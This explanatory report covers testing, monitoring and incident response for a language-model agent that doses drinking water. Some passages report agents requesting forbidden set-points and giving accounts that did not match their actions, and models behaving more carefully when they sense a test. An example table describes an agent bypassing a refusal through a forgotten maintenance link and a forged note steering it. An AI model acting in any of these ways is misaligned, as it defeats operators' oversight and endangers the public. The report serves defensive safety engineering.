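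During replay, the agent should see only the data that was available at the plant at each hour. A technician's note from the next morning, for example, may reveal the answer. Engineers should also judge each dose the agent chooses by the pH it would have produced, because the operators' recorded doses were not always right.

In both replay and shadow running, the agent never sees the effect of its own doses. The frozen sensor in the archive, for example, leads the agent to keep raising its dose. With the same fault in shadow running, the water would stay normal and the engineers would see only a widening gap between the agent's doses and the actual ones. In a simulation, the rising dose would make the simulated water dangerous. The waterworks therefore needs the simulation even if it has years of records to replay.

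In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the pump and the water, including the electrical signal a pH probe would send. The test can catch a controller that misreads the agent's "8 milligrams per litre" as 8% of pump speed. It also shows whether commands arrive on time. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to test AI for delays and for compatibility with existing equipment. The agencies add that virtual controllers can speed up testing when engineers don't need to model the physical effects.

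Companies have used a similar sequence with AI that is not based on language models. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes how Aramco and the equipment maker Yokogawa installed controllers in a unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a detailed simulator using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and tested them against a wide range of disturbances. It then introduced them one subsection at a time, leaving the plant's safety interlocks intact. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. The sequence would suit the dosing agent too, but unlike that agent, these controllers do not have to interpret maintenance notes.

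Evonik's models are at a stage between shadow running and live control, since operators see each recommendation and decide whether to use it. Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators received a dashboard based on such a model in late 2024. Visible recommendations are useful to operators but make a poor test of the model, because operators may drift towards its answers and then seem to confirm them. During shadow running, the waterworks should hide the agent's proposals from the operators on shift and compare them with the operators' actions afterwards.

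### What to count besides success

In *Narrow and Deep*, an agent reached its target in most runs while often asking for things it was not allowed to do. *Narrow and Deep* (2026), published in October, reports 14 live runs in which language model agents had to bring the dew point or the temperature of industrial air-handling equipment into a target band. They succeeded in 12 runs. But of the 61 commands that reached the safety layer between the agents and the plant, the layer refused 25:

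- **Forbidden set-point:** 15 commands tried to change a set-point that the agent could not use in that run.
- **Total change too large:** 9 commands would have exceeded the limit on cumulative change.
- **Single step too large:** 1 command went further than the permitted step.

A refused command is not necessarily dangerous. Eleven of the 15 forbidden requests concerned the chilled-water set-point. The agents were getting advice from the plant's stored knowledge to adjust it together with the supply-air set-point, but their permissions did not let them do so. An engineer who read only the success rate would not have known to resolve this conflict.

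The waterworks should count every harmful set-point the agent proposes, including those the gate blocks. It should take the count from the gate's log, because the agents' reports in *Narrow and Deep* did not always match what they had done.

Missed faults need to be counted separately from how steadily the agent controls the process. In the kiln test at RISE, none of the AI models noticed that the moisture sensor was drifting, so the timber was damaged without an alarm, according to etn.se. An agent that trusts a drifting sensor can keep the displayed moisture on target while the real moisture moves away, so it would score well on a measure of steady control.

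The article does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the test shows that several models can miss such a fault, but not how often they would or whether a newer model would do better. The test is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists the project as running from April 2026 to April 2029.

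RISE attributes part of the difficulty to missing context. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system, so its researchers are working on ways to tell agents what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are plausible. This should help agents catch implausible readings, but it will help less with slow drift, because each reading remains plausible until the damage is done. At the waterworks, the engineers could simulate a pH probe drifting at several speeds, with and without a second probe for comparison, and record how far the water's pH changes before the agent reports a problem.

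False alarms matter because real faults are rare. Suppose a probe fault develops in one hour out of 1,000, and the agent reports 90% of these faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Operators would receive about 8 real alarms a year and 88 false ones. A supplier could accurately describe this agent as 99% correct in normal conditions, yet only one in 12 of its alarms would be real.

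Tests also have to include hours when the agent lacks the data to answer. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 test scenarios about the cooling equipment of a data centre, drawing on 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 maintenance orders. In one scenario, an operator asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use in the coming week. The chiller had been off for the preceding days and its recorded power was zero, so the agent passes only if it says that the data do not support a forecast. For the dosing agent, the engineers could remove a reading, freeze it, or deliver it an hour late, and check that the agent either sets a safe dose or hands back control each time.

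Finally, the waterworks should count how often the agent hands back control when it should, and how often a check outside the agent has to take control away. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a car safety standard that requires an automated system to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for and switch to a safe fallback. In one of the temperature runs in *Narrow and Deep*, the agent kept requesting further changes after reaching its cumulative limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

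### Results from grid and chemical plant tests

Benchmarks for industrial agents are new, and their results are uneven. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026) tested four language models in June on a standard model grid with 39 connection points. Grid operators want to know which pairs of simultaneous equipment failures would overload the remaining lines, and this grid had 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could run an exact calculation on 80 of them and then had to report the 20 worst, with supporting calculations. Mylonas and colleagues repeated the task on eight variants of the grid with different loads and generation.

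| Method | Average share of the 20 worst pairs reported with evidence |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that checks pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R-35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% |

Every agent had the simple rule among its tools, so GPT-5.5 could have matched it by taking the rule's first 80 pairs. Instead, its results varied widely between the grid variants. Command-R checked some of the worst pairs but submitted a final report in only one of the eight variants. None of the models tried to reduce the danger by changing the generators' output, although they had a tool for that too. Newer models may do better, but an owner should always run the established method beside the agent, because a ranking of AI models alone would have put GPT-5.5 first without showing that a simple rule beat it.

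Mylonas and colleagues also define a "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous cases that the agent's report omits or doesn't support with a calculation. It measures the error that matters most on a grid, but it also depends on how many cases the report can hold. In their test, 52 pairs counted as dangerous and the report had room for 20, so even a perfect report would have a false-safe rate of 62%.

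*PowerBench* (September 2026) found that several leading language models did reasonably well on questions about a single device in a power system but struggled when the analysis covered several devices. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. So even if a log at the waterworks shows that the agent opened the technician's note, the agent may still have used it incorrectly.

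*OperAItor*, the simulated chemical plant, compares agents by what happens to the process they control. It has 20 scenarios, each with one or more simultaneous faults. In results published in November 2026, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios when no agent was used. It stopped in 5 to 8 when GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B controlled it and their commands were checked. Not every remaining stop was the agent's fault, because in four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action that the researchers evaluated would have saved the plant.

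The results for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in that study, show why engineers should test an agent together with its checks. It had 13 stops with no check on its commands, 7 when fixed rules checked them, and 15 when a second call to the same model judged each one.

Other tests add an attacker. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a team of language model agents runs a simulated nuclear plant while an attacker sends messages intended to mislead the team.

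The US Department of Energy is building a testbed called Stormbreaker where owners can run such tests themselves. CESER (2026), the department's office for energy security and emergencies, announced the project, developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in July. CESER argues that a traditional benchmark changes only the model, while an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker users can change one of these at a time and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder step by step until the agent fails. The announcement gives no results, but this last method suits the dosing agent well. An engineer learns more from knowing that the agent notices a drift of 0.3 in a day but misses 0.1 than from a pass mark.

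### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, engineers set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n runs without a failure.

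| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful set-points a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 88 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.88 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.0088 |

The waterworks therefore needs 30,000 failure-free trials to support its assumed rate of one in 10,000. At one dose an hour, that is almost three and a half years of shadow running. Confirming a supplier's claim of one in a million this way would take 342 years at one site. An agent that passed all 20 of *OperAItor*'s scenarios could still have a failure rate of about 14%.

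This is why the waterworks' plan asks for 3,000 clean hours, or 125 days. That is long enough to test the more cautious assumption, that one set-point in 1,000 is harmful. If the engineers design the trip for that rate, the test is shorter, but the owner has to buy a more reliable trip.

A single failure makes the test much longer. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the owner would need about 47,000 trials to support a bound of one in 10,000. If the engineers correct the fault instead of continuing the test, the count starts again, as it would after a model update, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

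A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than the waterworks needs, would have at least one failure in 30,000 trials about a quarter of the time. The supplier would then be tempted to rerun the test and report only the attempt with no failures. The owner should set the number of trials in the contract and ask for the record of every attempt.

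Engineers can save effort by testing difficult situations separately. If ambiguous notes affect one decision in 200, as assumed earlier, the agent can mishandle up to 2% of them before those errors alone exceed one in 10,000 decisions. The owner needs only 150 error-free trials on such notes to support that limit. Ordinary hours still need tens of thousands of trials, but the owner can replay those from the archive. Errors in both groups count toward the total, so the owner would have to double both numbers of trials to show that the overall rate is below one in 10,000.

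### Why clean trials can mislead

The rule assumes that trials are independent, and clustered errors break that assumption. If one misread note can spoil a whole day's doses, a year of shadow running contains only about 365 trials, and a year without errors is still compatible with an average of three bad days a year. Running the same 30 scenarios 100 times each shows how much the agent's answers vary from run to run, but it covers only 30 situations, so the runs do not count as 3,000 independent trials.

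The trials also have to resemble real operation, and a simulator contains only what its builders included. *OperAItor* has a check that predicts a command's effect by running a copy of the simulated plant. The copy uses the same equations and starts from the plant's exact state, which no real operator knows. The researchers chose this to compare the checks without model errors, but a check at a real plant would do worse. In the feeder study, false readings made a simulation-based gate approve most of the unsafe requests.

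A test on real data may miss rare events. If the waterworks switches to its more alkaline source about once in five years, a 125-day trial has roughly a 7% chance of including the switch. Engineers can add the event to a simulation, but then they have to decide what it looks like. *AssetOpsBench* suggests that public records will be of little help. Of the 135 public industrial datasets that Patel and colleagues examined, only one included maintenance orders or other operating context, and none linked sensor history to the actions that followed.

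A language model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in service. The signs could be an invented plant name, unusually tidy notes, or a new fault every ten minutes. Engineers could not then tell from a clean record whether the agent would behave as well in service. Shadow running reduces this risk because the readings and notes are real. After each proposed dose, the software should also send the agent the same confirmation a live pump would. Engineers can mix simulated faults into long stretches of ordinary data, at intervals plausible for the works.

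### What general AI evaluation asks for

NIST's framework leaves the tests and tolerances to each organisation, but later evaluation frameworks are more specific. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) also treats benchmark scores alone as an incomplete basis for trusting a system. It assesses eight dimensions, including safety, robustness and human oversight, and reports each separately so that high ability cannot hide poor safety. For agents, it examines the whole course of actions as well as the final answer.

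They leave real-time control out of their scope because they consider the instruments for evaluating it too immature, and their thresholds show how much it differs from what they usually evaluate. An agent automatically receives the lowest safety grade if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe. At 19%, the dosing agent would write about 1,660 harmful set-points a year without triggering that rule, although it might still receive a low grade under the ordinary grading.

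Their confidence intervals are uninformative when a test records no failures, which is the case that matters most to a safety engineer. Each score has a bootstrap interval, calculated by repeatedly drawing samples from the observed results. If those results contain no failures, neither will any of the samples, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the agent passed 20 trials or 30,000. An owner who receives such an interval should ask for the number of trials and divide three by that number, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

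Al-Refai and colleagues, who write about critical systems, come closer to what a plant needs. They recommend stress tests, cases at the edge of the operating conditions, and evidence that small errors do not grow into system failures. They also want developers to report measures such as policy adherence and goal drift directly rather than infer them from task success. But a waterworks would still have to decide which errors count as harmful and how many it can accept.

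Public benchmarks can also lose their value as developers use them, because a model that saw the test questions in training may score well more from memory than ability. Raza and colleagues discard a benchmark's result when their measure of this contamination reaches 0.40. The waterworks could use published scores to choose two or three models to try. It should then write its own scenarios, based on its notes and fault records, for the tests that decide whether an agent may control the pump, and keep some of them from the supplier.

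## Running the agent: monitoring, changes and incidents

When a waterworks finishes its tests, it knows how one version of the agent behaved at one plant over a few months. Both will change as technicians replace probes, new contractors write their notes differently, and the supplier releases another model. The owner has to keep checking that the test results still apply and be able to take back control of the pump at any hour if they don't.

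### What to log

The owner should first establish whether an AI system can write to the plant. In a 2026 survey of industrial organisations by the SANS Institute, which trains cyber security staff, 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption*, 2026). Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, the respondents did not know. Typically an AI company, a cloud host and an automation vendor each supply a part, and none of them documents whether the combination can send a command. The waterworks could find out during a planned stop by trying to send a harmless value over each connection.

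CISA and its partners ask owners to list every AI component, and everything that relies on one, and to log the inputs and outputs. At the waterworks, the record for each dose could contain:

- the pH and flow readings, with the time each instrument took them
- the full text of every note the agent read
- the versions of the model and of its instructions
- every tool call, including those the gate refused
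- the dose the agent requested, the dose the pump's controller received, and the pH an hour later

Those 8,760 records a year cost little to store. The agencies also want the log to identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary machine. If the agent used an operator's account, the log would attribute its doses to the operator, and engineers could not block the agent without also blocking the operator. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises owners to catalogue all such non-human accounts and keys before an incident.

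The agent must not be able to edit the log. An agent's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, as the air-handling tests showed, so investigators need a record made outside the agent.

### What to watch

Some changes, such as model drift, are too slow to show up in a single record. The agencies warn that changing the production process can cause drift. Their monitoring example uses statistical process control, in which engineers measure how much a quantity normally varies and investigate values outside that range.

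At the waterworks, the quantity could be the difference between the agent's dose and the dose the old controller would have chosen. Suppose this difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 milligrams per litre. A common rule flags any difference larger than three standard deviations in either direction, here 0.9 milligrams per litre. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rule gives about 24 false warnings a year. It is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A shift of 0.3 milligrams per litre would take about 44 hours on average to trigger a warning.

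A daily average is more sensitive. If the hours were independent, its standard deviation would be 0.06, and the same shift would be noticeable within a day. But neighbouring hours are rarely independent, so the engineers should set the band from the spread of past daily averages.

This comparison cannot detect probe errors, because the old controller reads the same probes as the agent and will choose the same bad dose. The engineers should also compare the agent's probe readings with those from the trip's own probe, sent over a one-way signal that cannot disturb the trip, and with laboratory samples.

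They should also monitor how close the agent comes to its limits. The gate passes a dose of 11.9 milligrams per litre just as it passes one of 8, so a log of refusals stays empty until the agent reaches 12. Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends flagging values outside the normal operating range as well as rejecting those the equipment cannot take. This would expose the conflict described earlier between the agent and an older pH controller, because the dose rises to its limit while the pH looks normal.

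### When conventional control takes over

CISA and its partners leave the thresholds for returning to conventional control to each owner. The thresholds below are examples, in addition to the operating limits set earlier.

| What the plant measures | Warn the operator | Return to conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the pH reading | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Gap between the agent's probes and the trip's probe | pH 0.15 | pH 0.3 |
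| Daily average gap between the agent's dose and the old controller's | 0.2 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L |
| Dose | Above 9.5 or below 5 mg/L | |
| Daily allowance for increases | Two-thirds used | |
| Requests the gate refuses in a day | 1 | 3 |
| Model version | | Any change the engineers have not approved |
| Demand on the trip | | Any |

The switch back to conventional control should be automatic, but only a person should return control to the agent, and only after finding out what went wrong. Otherwise a fault that comes and goes would make the dose swing up and down.

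The fallback can cause the overdose it is meant to prevent. Suppose the tested fixed dose is 7 milligrams per litre, and the agent has correctly cut the dose to 5 because the source water has turned alkaline. Switching to 7 would then add too much sodium hydroxide. A safer rule is to use the lower of 7 and the present dose, because too little sodium hydroxide does harm only over months.

### Management of change

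Chemical plants have a rule called management of change, under which qualified people review any modification before use. The rule exists because small changes have caused fatal accidents. In 1974, workers at the Flixborough plant in England bypassed a damaged reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed two months later, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

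In the United States, plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals must have a written procedure for managing changes. Before making a change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last, and who authorises it. They must also tell and train the staff it affects. The rule exempts replacements that meet the original specification, such as a new valve of the same design.

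A language model in a supplier's cloud does not fit this rule well. The supplier can replace it overnight under the same product name, without anyone at the plant changing anything. The new version can interpret the same note differently, even though the change may look like a replacement of the same kind. Editing the agent's instructions, adding a tool or changing the filter on its output can also change how the agent behaves.

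The timing is also a problem. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the dosing agent's 125-day shadow run never finishes.

CISA and its partners do not resolve the conflict. They mention change management as a way for people to review an AI system's recommendations, but they also tell owners to update models regularly and refine them with new plant data. They want validation in simulation before deployment, but under the plant rule every model update is itself a modification.

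The waterworks has three options:

| Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | The test results stay valid while the plant stays the same | Known weaknesses stay too, and the supplier may retire the version |
| Accept updates and retest each one | The owner gets improvements and security fixes | Testing costs recur, and the old version must stay available meanwhile |
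| Refuse remote models and run one on site | The supplier cannot change it unseen, and it works without the internet | The owner has to buy and maintain the hardware, and may get a weaker model |

Retesting takes less work if the engineers run both versions on the same archived hours and examine every case where the doses differ by more than, say, 0.5 milligrams per litre. This comparison shows what the update changed, but misses errors that both versions make.

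The waterworks has little need for the newest model to set an hourly dose. Its best choice is probably a frozen version on its own server, with one or two planned updates a year that each go through the full tests. If it uses a supplier's cloud, the contract should commit the supplier to a fixed version and at least six months' notice before retiring it, to leave time for the shadow run. CISA and its partners also suggest terms that require the supplier to disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice and give the operator control over when AI features are on. If a supplier refuses to commit to a fixed version, the agent should only read data and make recommendations.

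A new probe position or a different strength of sodium hydroxide can make an agent wrong even when its model has not changed. The review form for any change on the dosing line should therefore include a question about whether the change affects what the agent reads.

### Stopping safely

In IT, people usually contain an incident by disconnecting the affected machine and cancelling its passwords. In a plant, the physical danger may continue after they do this.

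| Equipment | If someone only disconnects the AI | A safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing pump | It keeps pumping the last dose | Switch to the fallback dose or stop the pump, then hold back any over-dosed water |
| Steam turbine | It holds its last target | Shut off the steam before disconnecting the generator, so that the turbine does not overspeed, and keep oil flowing to the bearings |
| Power grid | Generators keep their last settings while demand changes | Return balancing to conventional control and keep the lines live |

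Saul recommends drawing up a decision tree in advance, starting with what the owner can isolate "without breaking production" and the consequences of doing nothing. Plant operators first have to check whether the isolation could hurt someone. At the waterworks, one switch on the pump's controller could make it reject all further commands from the agent and set the fallback dose. The agent's server can stay on, disconnected from the pump, so that investigators can read its memory.

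Returning to conventional automation is only the first fallback. If an attacker or a software fault has also disabled the supervisory computers, people have to run the process by hand. In a 2026 SANS survey of 696 industrial practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could keep up safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

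Security chiefs were much more confident than practitioners. In a smaller, parallel survey, all the chiefs who responded expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of their IT, and 62% were counting on temporary manual control. Yet only 58% of exercises required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to take part. The practitioners' answers are more credible because they would be the ones operating the plant by hand, but both surveys rely on people's own estimates.

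The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report drawing on four roundtables, argues that this kind of resilience should be a central objective of US policy on AI security. A single works can act sooner by testing its resilience plan at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode, as SANS recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. At the waterworks, 48 hours of manual operation would require 48 hourly samples with a portable meter and at least four 12-hour shifts, including two nights. A practice run would show whether enough people know how to do it. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

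### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents that AI agents themselves cause. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs in July.

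The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed to set the scope of its task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the actions. One example they give is an agent "manipulating physical actuators in unauthorized ways". A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

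| Event at the waterworks | Under the October definitions |
|---|---|
| After the gate refuses a dose, the agent finds a forgotten maintenance link and writes to the pump through it | Control incident |
| The agent tries to change the pH alarm, and the software blocks it | Probably a near miss |
| A forged note tells the agent to raise the dose, and it does | Not a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction |
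| The agent misreads an honest note and writes a harmful dose within its limits | Neither, because it stayed within its task and did it badly |

This waterworks has most reason to expect the last event, but an owner who adopted the definitions as a reporting rule would have no category for it. The distinctions also matter little at first, because an operator who sees the pH rising cannot know which of the four events is happening and has to make the pump safe in every case.

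The practices fall into five stages. National Law Review summarises them all, and the last column adds what a waterworks would need.

| Stage | Some of the agencies' recommendations | What the waterworks needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents the least access they need, build ways to stop them quickly, hold drills | A tested fallback dose and people who can set the pump by hand |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its software, the host computer and the network | Measurements of the water that do not pass through the agent |
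| Respond | Preserve the logs, shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones, revoke credentials | A safe state first, then a decision about the water already dosed |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies and replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it | Checked probes and flushed pipes, with conventional control running before the agent returns |
| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | A call to the drinking-water regulator, and to homes if over-dosed water has left the works |

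NIST is also working on guidance for a wider range of failures. On 2 November it published Internal Report 8621, on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST finalised the current edition of SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, in April 2025 (NIST, 2025) and plans to update it. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cyber security incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would be the natural place for the misread note, but NIST has set no deadlines.

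### One night at the waterworks

In this invented incident, the works has installed all the thresholds in the earlier table except the comparison with the trip's probe and the check on the model version. The usual dose is 8 milligrams per litre, the agent aims for a pH of 8.2, and the trip acts at 9.5.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21:40 | A technician finds a leak in the thin pipe that carries treated water past the agent's two pH probes. The technician shuts the pipe and types "sample line to pH probes isolated, repair in the morning". |
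| 22:00 | The probes now sit in still water and read 7.9. The agent reads the note but treats the readings as current, and raises the dose to 9. The gate approves, because the dose is in range, the probes agree and their time stamps are fresh. |
| 23:00 | The probes still read 7.9, and the agent raises the dose to 10. Two warnings appear, one for a high dose and one for the daily allowance. The only operator on shift is on the phone about a burst main. |
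| 00:00 | The agent raises the dose to 11, which uses up the allowance. |
| 00:20 | The operator sees that the pH has not moved while the dose has risen by 3. The trip's panel shows 9.0, and a portable meter agrees. |
| 00:30 | The operator turns the switch on the pump's controller. The dose falls to 7, and the controller stops accepting the agent's commands. A sample from the storage tank reads 8.4, so the town's supply stays on. |
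| 01:00 to 07:00 | The old controller cannot take over, because it reads the same probes. The operator keeps the fixed dose and takes a sample every hour. |
| 07:30 | The technician repairs the pipe, the probes match the portable meter, and the old controller takes over. |
| 09:00 | The log shows that the supplier replaced the model at 18:00 the previous day. |
| 11:00 | Engineers replay the night ten times on each version. The old one hands back control at 22:00 in nine runs, and the new one does so in two. |
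| 14:00 | The manager limits the agent to reading data, and the engineers install the two missing thresholds. |

Nobody was hurt, and nothing required the trip to act. If the operator had stayed on the phone, the dose would have remained at 11 until the gate's third refusal at 03:00. Comparing the agent's probes with the trip's would have returned control by 22:00, and checking the version would have done so four hours earlier.

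The agent broke no limit and no attacker was involved, so this was neither a control incident nor a cyber attack, but it still deserves a full record. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, suggests recording the agent's assignment and tools, what it did, the evidence, how people detected and contained the problem, any effect on others, and the conditions for restarting. It also advises separating observations from guesses about what the agent intended. In this case, the replay is an observation, and the claim that the new version did not understand the word "isolated" is a guess.

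If the supplier restores the old version, the agent could be back in service within days, after the engineers replay the night with the new thresholds. The new version would need another 125 days of shadow running.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had a similar problem with an update on public roads. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, gives the dates:

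| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages across the fleet |
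| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's fix for the fault reached its whole fleet 56 days after the first known case. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault.

The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking the school bus and drove it on to clear the bus's path. A review of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed this fault, because it arose from the interaction between that method and the older feature.

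The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The mistake was a person's wrong answer to the right query, so a test that replayed only the autumn cases would not have caught it.

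On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

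Waymo responded faster to a different fault in 2026 because it did not wait for new software. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit and failed to stop fully. The same day, Waymo tightened the weather conditions in which its cars may drive and updated their maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Four days later it began recalling 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still under development. After a bad night, the waterworks could similarly narrow the agent's range to 7 to 9 milligrams per litre in the morning and look for the cause in the afternoon.

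## Assigning responsibility and making the safety case

Several parties contributed to the failure on the night the dosing agent kept raising the dose in response to readings from still water. The supplier had replaced the model that evening. The integrator, the firm that connected the agent to the plant, had set the agent up to trust any reading with a recent time stamp. A technician had shut the sample pipe without switching the agent off, and the waterworks' engineers had not installed two of their planned thresholds. None of them was reckless, but the waterworks would have been accountable for the whole failure if over-dosed water had reached homes.

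### What each party knows and controls

Six kinds of organisation share the risk, although one company may fill several of the roles.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the language model, and some of its weaknesses | The model, its updates and the date it withdraws a version | That someone is using the model to dose drinking water |
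| Agent builder | The agent's instructions, tools and memory | What the agent can read and which commands it can send | Why the model reads a note as it does, and this plant's chemistry |
| Equipment vendor | How its pumps, controllers and trips fail | Their internal software, including built-in AI, and often a remote maintenance link | What else the plant has connected |
| Integrator | How the parts fit together at handover | The connections and the gate's first settings | Changes after handover |
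| Plant operator (here the waterworks) | Its water, staff, hazards and maintenance | Whether the agent runs, its limits, and the trip | The inside of the model, and often the supplier's changes to it |
| Regulator | The law, and incidents at many plants | Permits, inspections and penalties | Where agents are running, unless companies report it |

CISA and ASD's ACSC state in their OT principles that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. At the waterworks, the manager and engineers hold that responsibility. They decide whether the agent may change the pump's settings, but they cannot inspect the model that chooses the settings. Access to the model's internals would not help them much, because no engineer can use the internals to predict how the agent will interpret next week's notes.

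Plants already buy equipment that they cannot inspect. A waterworks does not examine the metal in a safety valve, but the manufacturer supplies failure data from thousands of similar valves and changes the part number when it changes the design. The waterworks can also close the line without asking the manufacturer. The buyer of an agent often lacks failure data, notice of changes and a way to shut the agent off without the supplier, so the contract has to provide for all three. A contract can also make the supplier pay for damage, but it does not normally relieve a water company of its legal duty to supply safe water.

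Al-Refai and colleagues describe accountability as the ability to reconstruct actions, failures and design choices and assign them to someone. For an agent, they write, this requires tamper-evident logs, versioned policies, a record of changes to its memory, ways for people to override it, and clear boundaries of responsibility over the system's whole life. On the night of the incident, the waterworks had a good log and an override switch, but nobody had settled who had to tell it about a new model.

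### How the frameworks divide the duties

The EU AI Act divides most duties between the provider and the deployer. In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a voluntary framework with more roles, for all 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarises the duties, of which these are a selection:

| Group | Some of its duties |
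|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet their own suppliers, control access, watch for anomalies, report vulnerabilities |
| AI developers | Design for security, assess real-world risks, be open with customers, support independent assessments |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Evaluate each use of AI, install safety mechanisms, set human oversight, share performance data, keep redundancy |
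| Civil society | Help to develop standards, support research, educate the public |
| Public sector | Regulate, fund research, support safe adoption |

DHS defined AI developers broadly enough to include the agent builder but did not list integrators as a separate group, although the integrator decides how the agent connects to the pump. The department ranked risks in four levels, largely by how far the damage would spread. Caustic water in one town's taps would probably fall in the lowest level, which covers flaws that impair service to a local population. An AI incident that causes significant financial loss is two levels higher.

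The framework soon lost the board that had helped DHS develop it. Members of the AI Safety and Security Board came from AI and chip companies, government and civil society, and the secretary expected them to apply the framework in their own organisations first. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board ended on 7 March, according to DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

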